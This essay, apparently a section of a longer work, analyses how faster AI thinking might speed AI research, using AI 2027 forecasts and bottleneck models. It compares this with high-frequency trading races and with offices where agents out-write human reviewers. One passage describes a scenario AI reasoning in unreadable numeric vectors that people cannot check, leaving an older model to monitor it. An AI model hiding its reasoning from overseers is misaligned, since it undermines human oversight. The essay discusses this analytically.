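AI experiments are computer programs, so AI research, like mathematics, doesn't have to wait for cells or patients. Its results can also improve the researchers themselves. If a laboratory finds a more efficient way to run its models, it can run more or faster AI researchers on the same chips, and they may find the next improvement sooner. Most forecasts of very rapid progress in AI depend on this feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues note that the loop could in principle make growth faster and faster, but that nobody knows when delays and shortages would start to slow it down. Chips are likely to run short, because AI researchers need them both to run experiments and to think.

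### Thirty times as many researchers, thirty times faster

*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times faster than they would without AI. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a later passage, in which OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of a far more capable model by November 2027.

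*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains the reasoning behind such numbers. It assumes that each copy writes about 400 tokens a second, some 120 times as fast as a person speaks, but counts four copies as one worker at k = 30. Here k measures how fast tasks are finished, so a job that takes the best coder 30 hours takes the AI one hour. OpenAI's Ultrafast service already exceeds the assumed writing speed, but this does not show whether a model at that speed can do a top researcher's whole job.

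The supplement measures progress by a multiplier. If the multiplier is 5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as people alone would in five.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job | July 2027 | 25 |
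| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research far beyond the best human's | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of thinking, far better than any human | April 2028 | 2,000 |

In both the second and third rows, the AI researchers are 30 times faster than people and outnumber the company's human researchers 30 to 1. The tenfold rise in the multiplier between those rows therefore comes entirely from greater ability, especially at choosing experiments.

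Kokotajlo and Lifland get the multiplier of 25 by imagining a human laboratory changed one step at a time. Making everyone 30 times faster, without adding chips, speeds up progress 7 times. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making all of them as good as the best one multiplies it by another 2.5. Copies of one model would share its blind spots, which roughly halves the total, to 26.

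The evidence for these steps is weak. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading laboratories, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher at k = 30 has a thirtieth as much compute per subjective day, and so would progress at 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times the normal speed.

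Kokotajlo and Lifland also made an estimate from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 copies working 30 times faster. The guesses ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for ability, and got 24.

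The close agreement between the two methods surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of their acquaintances. Another method, which multiplied separate guesses about each way AI could help, gave 417, and they set it aside as too high. The five employees' guesses about separate improvements also multiplied to more than their direct estimate, giving 14, almost three times as much. Perhaps the improvements overlap, so multiplying them counts some gains twice.

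AI Futures Project has since replaced the original calculations with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it predicts smaller research speed-ups before that point.

### Twenty fast researchers or a thousand slow ones

Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's results, which a faster researcher can avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this loss with an exponent, λ, which they set at 0.75, so doubling the staff increases effective research effort by only 68%.

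If N is the number of researchers and speed escapes the loss completely, then

effective labour = k × N^λ

Suppose the same compute can run either 1,000 copies of an AI researcher at human speed or 20 copies at 50 times human speed (k = 50). Both teams do 1,000 researcher-hours of thinking per hour.

| λ | 1,000 copies at human speed | 20 copies at k = 50 | Advantage of the fast team |
|---|---|---|---|
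| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.75 | 178 | 473 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 224 | 7.1 times |

The advantage is 50^(1 − λ), so it grows as duplication gets worse. A human laboratory would lose a lot of expertise by cutting its staff to 20, but copies of one model all have the same expertise. Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. It might be lower than for people, because identical copies tend to have the same ideas, or higher, because they can share notes quickly and divide the work deliberately.

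The example also assumes that running a copy faster takes no extra compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates what 1,000 specialised chips of 2027 could do running either as many copies as possible or a few copies very fast. Its planned setting for early 2027 is between the two. The last two columns below apply the formula, counting a copy at 45 tokens a second as one researcher.

| Copies per 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each copy | Total tokens per second | Effective labour, λ = 0.75 | Effective labour, λ = 0.5 |
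|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 17,100 | 660 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 23,200 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 5,300 | 950 |

Making the copies five times faster reduces total output by only 13%, which is well worth it at either value of λ. Making them another six times faster cuts the remaining output by 92%. A laboratory with these chips should therefore choose a moderate speed, even though serial thought is more valuable per hour.

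These chips are hypothetical, and the forecast doesn't fully allow for delays in communication between them. Speed costs more at today's prices. A fast mode that generates tokens 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token would reduce the effective labour that a fixed budget buys by 25% if λ is 0.75, and raise it by 12% if λ is 0.5.

### Experiments that take as long as before

The main objection to forecasts like AI 2027 is that faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which may keep many chips busy for days. In a well-run laboratory, the chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code. If everyone suddenly thinks 30 times faster, the queue for chips gets longer, and the laboratory can run only 12 days' worth of experiments in each subjective year.

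Suppose a team spends five days writing code, three days running an experiment and two days studying the result and planning the next one. At k = 30, the seven days of thinking take 5.6 hours, but the experiment still takes three days, so the team works about three times faster. To work 25 times faster, it would have to finish each experiment in four hours, or learn about eight times as much from each three-day run.

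Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could do some of both. They estimate that superhuman coders would make the writing of code about 100 times faster, and that better use of the chips would turn this into a fivefold gain in research:

- The company could concentrate its chips on the best project. A team that normally has a fifth of them would now go only about 1.5 times faster with all of them, because the chips would have nothing important to do while it wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could go about five times faster. Overall, they expect a gain of 1.5 to 3 times.
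- Researchers could choose smaller experiments, and projects that need less compute, for a gain of 1.2 to 2 times.
- The AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear, which would also gain 1.2 to 2 times.
- Each experiment could test more things at once, for a gain of 1.1 to 1.5 times.

All of these are guesses, and most concern savings that a laboratory can make only once. Once it has eliminated wasted runs, for example, faster coders can't save any more that way. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that returns would then diminish sharply unless AI became better than people at choosing experiments. They believe that AI could become at least a thousand times better at this than the best humans. Their survey of acquaintances suggests that this skill would make a company full of the best researchers progress about three times faster than one full of average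 researchers, which is weak evidence for a thousandfold improvement.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, defenders of the scenario answer the compute objection by arguing that smarter researchers find ways to do more with the same chips. They attribute about half of AI's growth since 2020 to such algorithmic savings. Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments to find the savings.

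Who is right depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, and extra thought is useless once experiments run short. If σ is below 1, extra thought helps, but the shortage of experiments eventually limits progress. At 1 or above, enough thought can make up for any shortage. A standard formula for the speed-up of research with a fixed supply of compute is

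speed-up = [ak^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight of thinking in research. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes k^a. The table chooses a so that every row agrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that a tenth of the compute allows 40% of normal progress, which means that researchers at k = 10 make progress four times faster.

| σ | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 30 | Speed-up at k = 1,000 | Limit |
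|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.9 | 24 | 84 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.7 | 64 | None |

For researchers 30 times faster than people, the choice of σ changes the answer by less than a factor of two, and the estimate of 7 fits the upper part of the range. At k = 1,000, the answers differ by a factor of 16, and a survey about having a tenth of the compute can't show which is right.

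Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that their results range from no substitution between inputs to easy substitution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper.

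The history of AI partly supports the sceptics. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold improvement in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6. If compute had stayed fixed, most of the improvement might never have appeared. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different methods.

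In AI 2027, OpenBrain partly solves the problem by moving chips to research experiments, whose share of compute rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Running the AI researchers takes only about 6%. Additional researchers would have too few chips for their experiments. Real laboratories may have less room to do this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute already went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The two estimates define experiments differently, which explains some of the gap, but a company that already uses most of its research compute this way can't increase the share ninefold.

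### How much the remaining human work limits progress

In the scenario "AI 2027", the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its human engineers after building Agent-3, because the model is still poor at deciding which research is worth doing. Tadepalli derives a limit on how much research a laboratory can do while some of its tasks still need people.

Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, weighted by the hours they would take a person, and let L be the amount of human labour. Each task i receives an amount of work r(i), and the total research output is

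R = (∫ r(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and it lies between 0 and 1. The exponent inside the integral is therefore negative, so the tasks with the least work affect the total most.

Now suppose that AI labour is unlimited. As r(i) grows without limit on the automated tasks, r(i) raised to a negative power shrinks to zero, so those tasks drop out of the integral. People spread their labour evenly over the remaining share, 1 − α, and each of these tasks gets L/(1 − α). The integral becomes

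(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ − 1)/σ)

Raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

R = (1 − α)^(σ/(σ − 1)) × L/(1 − α) = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the most research the laboratory can do, however many AI researchers it has and however fast they run. When σ is close to 0, the limit is L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's law with α in place of p. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can give ten times as much attention to each remaining task, and output can rise tenfold. A higher σ raises the limit, because very good work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human attention on the rest. For example, running a thousand experiments well may make it less important for a person to choose the best one.

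The table shows the limit when AI can do 90% of the tasks, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. The last column applies Tadepalli's full formula to a laboratory with 900 times as much AI labour as human labour, which is equivalent to 30 AI researchers at k = 30 for each human researcher.

| σ | Limit with unlimited AI labour | Output with 900 times as much AI labour |
|---|---|---|
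| Close to 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.61 | 370 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 460 |

Two people who agree that AI can do 90% of research tasks can thus disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the limit on research speed if they assume different values of σ. Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, comes from an economic model by Epoch, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. A forecast that gives the automated share but not σ is therefore of very little use for estimating how fast research could eventually go.

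With a realistic amount of AI labour, the disagreement shrinks to a factor of 46. At σ = 0.8, the laboratory is far below its limit of 100,000, because it would run out of AI researchers long before it ran out of human attention. More speed would still help a great deal. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory has reached 92% of its limit, and even infinitely fast researchers would add less than a tenth. It would gain far more by automating half of the remaining human tasks, which would raise the limit from 100 to 400.

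The formula assumes people can move freely to the tasks AI can't do. An engineer whose coding job disappears may be bad at choosing research directions, in which case the true limit is lower. Checking the AI's work also counts as a task. In AI 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain has an older model do most of the monitoring. Agent-3 also does some of its thinking in long lists of numbers, which people can't read but which may carry more than a thousand times as much information per step as text. If OpenBrain insisted that people check all this work, α would stay low however capable the model was.

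### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the figures that AI companies have begun to publish on how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

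None of these figures measures the speed of research. Lines of code measure only the output of coding, which AI has made much easier, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses AI, which suggests that it finds AI valuable but doesn't show how much faster its research goes. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. If that result holds up outside Anthropic's test, AI may soon take over choosing experiments.

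An Anthropic catalogue that Tadepalli describes comes closest to measuring α directly. It divides the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic publishes only the combined shares, so outsiders can't see which kinds of task still need people.

Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to ask whether AI research is already speeding itself up enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by 0.065 points, and find that algorithms have historically improved about as fast as research effort has grown. To sustain an acceleration, each extra 0.065 points must therefore increase research effort by at least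 1%, or about 15% per point.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high, and METR's survey would imply only 2% to 4%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

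That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The calculation assumes that their efficiency triples each year, but the paper also mentions an estimate of tenfold growth. With that figure, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But AI coding has grown rapidly, so research effort has probably grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

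Research could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from code that AI is good at optimising and half from a process it can't improve. Even if AI made the first half free, training would still cost half as much as before, and AI couldn't reduce the cost any further.

Tadepalli reaches a less definite answer by separating two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. It must also need less computation to run, or a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double both the pace that human labour allows and the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply. His central estimates are that each doubling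 of effort doubles the first 3.45 times and the second 1.07 times.

The second figure is barely above 1 and depends mainly on how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of ability, which is very uncertain. Estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. When Tadepalli drew random values from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning σ only 2%, because AI labour usually runs short before human labour does.

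He bases his estimate of the human limit on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, treating length as the only thing that makes a task hard. But choosing a research direction may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI model that can program for a day. His theoretical model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the acceleration could fail even when both of its conditions hold.

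However, the model may underestimate the value of speed, because it treats a doubling of speed like a doubling of staff and discounts both for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75 and a laboratory could use all its efficiency gains to speed up both its researchers and its experiments, the estimate would rise from 1.07 to 1.43. Chips that sped up the researchers but not the experiments would bring only part of that gain.

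## Financial trading, where machines already act far faster than people

A fast AI researcher is valuable because it may find things out sooner, but firms in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within millionths of a second, pay for speed mainly to act before one another. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions that they buy early access to price data and space for their computers inside the exchange's data centre. They also rent microwave links between cities, because a signal travels faster through air than through glass fibre. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a new cable between Chicago and New York at a reported cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but within a few years microwave links were faster.

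### A trade worth two pounds

Many shares trade on several exchanges at once. On each exchange, market makers post quotes, which are standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They profit from the gap between the two prices, called the spread. A quote stays in place until somebody accepts it or the market maker cancels it, so it goes stale when the price moves on another exchange. Trading against stale quotes is called latency arbitrage.

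Suppose that market makers on exchanges A and B are all buying a share at £10.00 and selling it at £10.01.

1. A large order on exchange A uses up the offers there, and the quotes rise to £10.02 for buying and £10.03 for selling.
2. Every firm that watches both exchanges learns of this at almost the same moment. On exchange B, a market maker is still offering 200 shares at £10.01.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to accept it.
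4. Exchange B's computer handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that firm gets the shares for £10.01 each and sells them on exchange A for £10.02, making £2 before fees. The other firms get a notice that they were too late.

The market maker has now sold shares for £10.01 that would cost £10.03 to replace. The firm that bought them knew nothing its rivals didn't, and even if all the firms were equally fast, one message would still have to arrive first. If six firms, including the market maker, were equally fast, the market maker would cancel its offer in time in only one race out of six.

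Market makers recover these losses from everyone else by widening the spread. In simplified form, a market maker breaks even when

n × s/2 = (r + q) × L

Here s is the spread, n is the number of trades with ordinary investors, r is the number of lost races, q is the number of trades with people who have private information, and L is the average loss on the trades counted in r and q. More lost races widen the spread, which investors pay even if they don't know about latency arbitrage.

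### Openings that got shorter but no less profitable

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a version of this trade using two investments that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. In their millisecond price data from 2005 to 2011, the two prices move almost identically over an hour but show hardly any correlation over a millisecond, because news of a change in one takes time to reach the other. During that time a trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

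The median opening of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, so the firms that closed these openings had become about 14 times faster. The median profit per opening stayed at roughly 0.08 index points for each unit traded, which suggests that competition was not removing the underlying problem. The number of openings depended mostly on how volatile prices were. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year, and by then a firm had to be faster than its rivals to get any of it.

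### Races that people cannot see

Nobody could tell from one pair of investments how much latency arbitrage there was in total. Ordinary market data don't help much, because they record completed trades but not failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had required the exchange to provide. The messages cover 43 trading days in 2015 and include the failed attempts. Their main definition of a race requires at least two participants going after the same quote within at most 500 microseconds (millionths of a second), with at least one success and one failure.

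They found 537 races a day in the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have landed as close together as those in a race only three or four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays in the exchange's equipment.

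The races in one share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22% of its trading by value took place in that time. Six firms won 82% of the races. Market makers cancelled first in only about a tenth of races, lower than the one in six in the example, partly because slower firms rarely tried.

Even Hanson's typical em would usually be too slow to win these races. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so an em at k = 1,000 would take about 200 microseconds. In roughly nine races out of ten, the first loser finished within 200 microseconds of the winner, so the em would usually arrive after both.

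The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of them had lost money one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth a total of about £60 million a year in British shares and just under $5 billion in shares worldwide in 2018. The worldwide figure is much less certain because they applied the British ratio of race profits to trading volume to every other country, whatever the structure of its markets, and different definitions of a race give anything from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where many prices move together and similar races take place.

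For most people the cost is tiny. Race profits come to 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues think households can safely ignore this cost but large investors can't. They therefore see some truth in both an industry lobbyist's claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth and the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is rigged.

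### What a lead is worth, and to whom

A firm can gain a great deal from speed when society gains almost nothing. Suppose six equally fast firms share the yearly £60 million. A telecommunications company then offers a faster link for £7 million a year, and any firm that has it becomes five times as likely to win a race as a firm without it.

| Firms with the link | Yearly profit of a firm with the link | Yearly profit of a firm without it | Total spent on links |
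|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £10 million | £0 |
| One | £23 million | £6 million | £7 million |
| All six | £3 million | – | £42 million |

The first firm to buy the link more than doubles its profit. The others then make more by buying it too, even the last, which would make only £2.3 million without it. Once all six have it, each wins as many races as before but makes £7 million a year less. If all six firms then became a thousand times faster, their messages would still arrive in the same order.

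The £42 million pays for engineers and equipment that could have done other work. In return, the price on the second exchange adjusts to the price on the first a few microseconds sooner. Probably no one outside the race can use that gain, because a pension fund deciding whether to buy a share, or a company deciding whether to issue new ones, takes hours or weeks.

Automated trading as a whole still has benefits. Aquilina and colleagues also write that the move from human dealers to computers clearly reduced the cost of trading. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 rollout of automatic quotes, which reached different shares at different times. Spreads in large shares narrowed as computers did more of the trading, and quotes reflected new information better. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2014) found that high-frequency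 traders overall traded in the direction that corrected temporary pricing errors.

Most of the fall in trading costs, however, came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. A market maker that updates its quotes in a tenth of a second can offer much better prices than one that has to shout across a trading floor. Cutting that time to a hundred-thousandth of a second brings far less benefit, except to the first firm to do it, which can gain much more.

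### Auctions ten times a second

As a remedy, Budish and colleagues propose what they call frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in, say, a tenth of a second instead of processing them one at a time, then hold an auction in which everyone who trades pays or receives the same price.

In the £2 trade, the market maker on exchange B would normally have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its 200 shares would have to outbid one another, raising the price until little or no profit remained. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news came so close to the end of the auction that one firm's order arrived in time and its rival's didn't. In an interval of 100,000 microseconds, the chance of this is about one in 10,000.

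Batch auctions would remove r from the market maker's break-even formula. Aquilina and colleagues divide race profits by what investors pay market makers outside races, and calculate that trading would cost about 17% less. This assumes that market makers compete hard enough to pass on the whole saving. Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second for a trade, which no person would notice.

Batching also suits the exchange's computers. An exchange can divide much of its work among many machines, but it has to match the orders for any one share one at a time. If a million messages arrived at the same instant, the last would have to wait for all the others. Backlogs like this may have contributed to a sudden swing in the price of American government bonds in October 2014. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued that continuous markets implicitly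 treat computers as infinitely fast, and that batching would make small crashes less likely.

Switching from continuous trading to frequent auctions is difficult because it would hurt the firms that win speed races and the exchanges that sell them fast connections. The Taiwan Stock Exchange moved in the opposite direction in 2020, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Some exchanges have tried the milder remedy of delaying orders. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, rejected another exchange's plan to delay only the orders that accept a quote. The delay would have given market makers a head start in cancelling their quotes, which the SEC thought unfair to other traders.

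### What people do while the machines trade

In automated trading, people write and test the programs before the market opens, decide how much each may buy or lose, and set the conditions under which an exchange stops trading. The programs then trade without a person approving individual trades.

According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, an investment company started a program on 6 May 2010 to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a bad rule, which was to try to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any real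 buyers left. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

The exchange's computer then detected that the next trades would push the price down too far and paused trading in the futures for five seconds. A person can read about 20 words in that time, so probably no one worked out what was happening. More buy orders came in during the pause, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares had no such pause. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with adding to the pressure that day by placing large orders he never meant to carry out. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

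American exchanges have since introduced price limits for individual shares. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which gives people time to talk to one another and change their instructions.

Such limits don't protect a firm from its own programs. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Staff were at work throughout but took about 45 minutes to find and stop the fault, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the program within seconds.

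### How far the case carries over to thinking

A trading program that reacts in 10 microseconds is 20,000 times faster than a person pressing a button. This is a value of k for one very simple task, comparing a few prices and sending a message, and the program can't use its speed for anything else. If it had to read a company's accounts before trading, it would be far slower, and some of the advantage would go to whoever understood the accounts best. Races between trading programs therefore provide little evidence of what a thousand years of thought would be worth.

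People can let trading programs run unsupervised more easily than they could a general digital mind, because a firm knows within seconds whether a trade made money, it can limit the loss in advance, and an exchange can cancel some trades afterwards. Few of these safeguards exist for a program that hires staff or advises patients.

The economics of this race also applies to other contests where the reward depends on arriving first. Sandberg counted patents among the prizes that can make a small lead valuable. Suppose two companies are about to finish the same drug, which will be worth £1 billion a year to patients. If the faster company wins the patent by one day, patients gain about £2.7 million from getting the drug a day sooner, while the company may gain billions. But unlike the trading firms, the two companies produce something that patients want. If faster thinking brought the drug forward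 by a year, patients would gain £1 billion whichever company won.

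## Offices where AI agents write faster than people can read

Unlike a trading firm, a company that has AI draft a contract or change a program may not learn for months whether the work was good, so it usually wants someone to read it first. Many companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, and these can easily write more than the staff can read. Several studies from 2026 measure how this affects the work.

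### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The most direct measurements come from Anthropic, whose staff use its own Claude models for much of their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, AI usage logs, output figures, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees. In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time. That count includes agents that run with nobody directing them (Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every employee hour, not counting the undirected agents. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one (Financial Express, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*).

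Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spent about 80% of a session's elapsed time waiting for a person. A faster agent could therefore shorten only about 20% of the session (p = 0.2 in Amdahl's law), so even an infinitely fast agent would finish the average session only 1.25 times as fast. If people answered in half the time, Anthropic's current agents would finish it 1.67 times as fast.

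The share of employees' sessions spent managing agents, or "meta-work", also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), this work includes writing instructions for groups of agents, giving agents performance reviews, and setting up one agent to sort the others' requests. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working week employees spend managing agents.

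Someone has to sort the requests because agents are bad at ranking them. One engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, points out that an agent can't judge whether an interruption is worthwhile if it has no information about what the person is doing.

Colleagues also demand more attention. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's rapid growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

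### What 424 hours of reading means

Wilmers and colleagues also estimate how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is 20,000 tokens an hour. The table gives their reading times, as Hochstein reports them, and the token counts calculated from those times.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Tokens per week | Share a person could read in 40 hours |
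|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 | All |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 | All |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million | 9% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9% of the week's output. Even reading for all 168 hours of the week wouldn't be enough to finish it.

A single agent running at an ordinary speed could produce this much. At 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, one copy writing without a break would produce 8.5 million tokens in 44 hours. On the Ultrafast service, it would take a little over three hours.

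The 424 hours overstate the problem in one respect, because nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. Much of a coding agent's output consists of notes to itself, commands, and drafts that it later replaces. If only one token in 20 matters, the engineer's reading falls to 21 hours a week. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose. Someone looking for a flaw in a program, or comparing each figure with an invoice, reads much more slowly. At a fifth of that speed, the 21 hours become 106. The engineer's load could therefore be half a working week or more than two, depending on how much of the output matters and how fast the engineer can check it, neither of which is included in the reading-time estimate.

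### How much the waiting proves

Some of the waiting may happen at night. An agent that works for 4.8 hours in a session that stays open for 24 is idle 80% of the time. If all of that work falls within an eight-hour office day, the agent is busy for 60% of the hours when its employee is there to answer. People would still delay the result, but the office would be far less congested than the 80% figure suggests.

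A waiting agent also costs little. Even a copy of GPT-6.1 Sol that never stopped writing would cost about $1.60 an hour at standard speed, a small fraction of what an engineer earns. It makes sense to keep several agents waiting if the engineer then never has to wait for one. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The idle time shows where the delay in a session comes from, but it loses a company money only if the company needed the result sooner.

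Figures on output are a better guide to whether work is getting through. Financial Express gives the changes between December 2025 and May 2026:

| Output per employee | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to a program) per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
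| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices processed per accounts-payable employee | 1.4 times |

Sales and recruitment gained much less than engineering, perhaps because a customer has to agree to each deal and a candidate to each job. That would fit a bottleneck in human decisions, but the evidence is only suggestive because the units aren't comparable. An engineer can split one change into five commits, while a hire always counts as one. Wilmers and colleagues also caution that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output rose sharply after they started. But the engineers who expected to gain most may have been the quickest to adopt.

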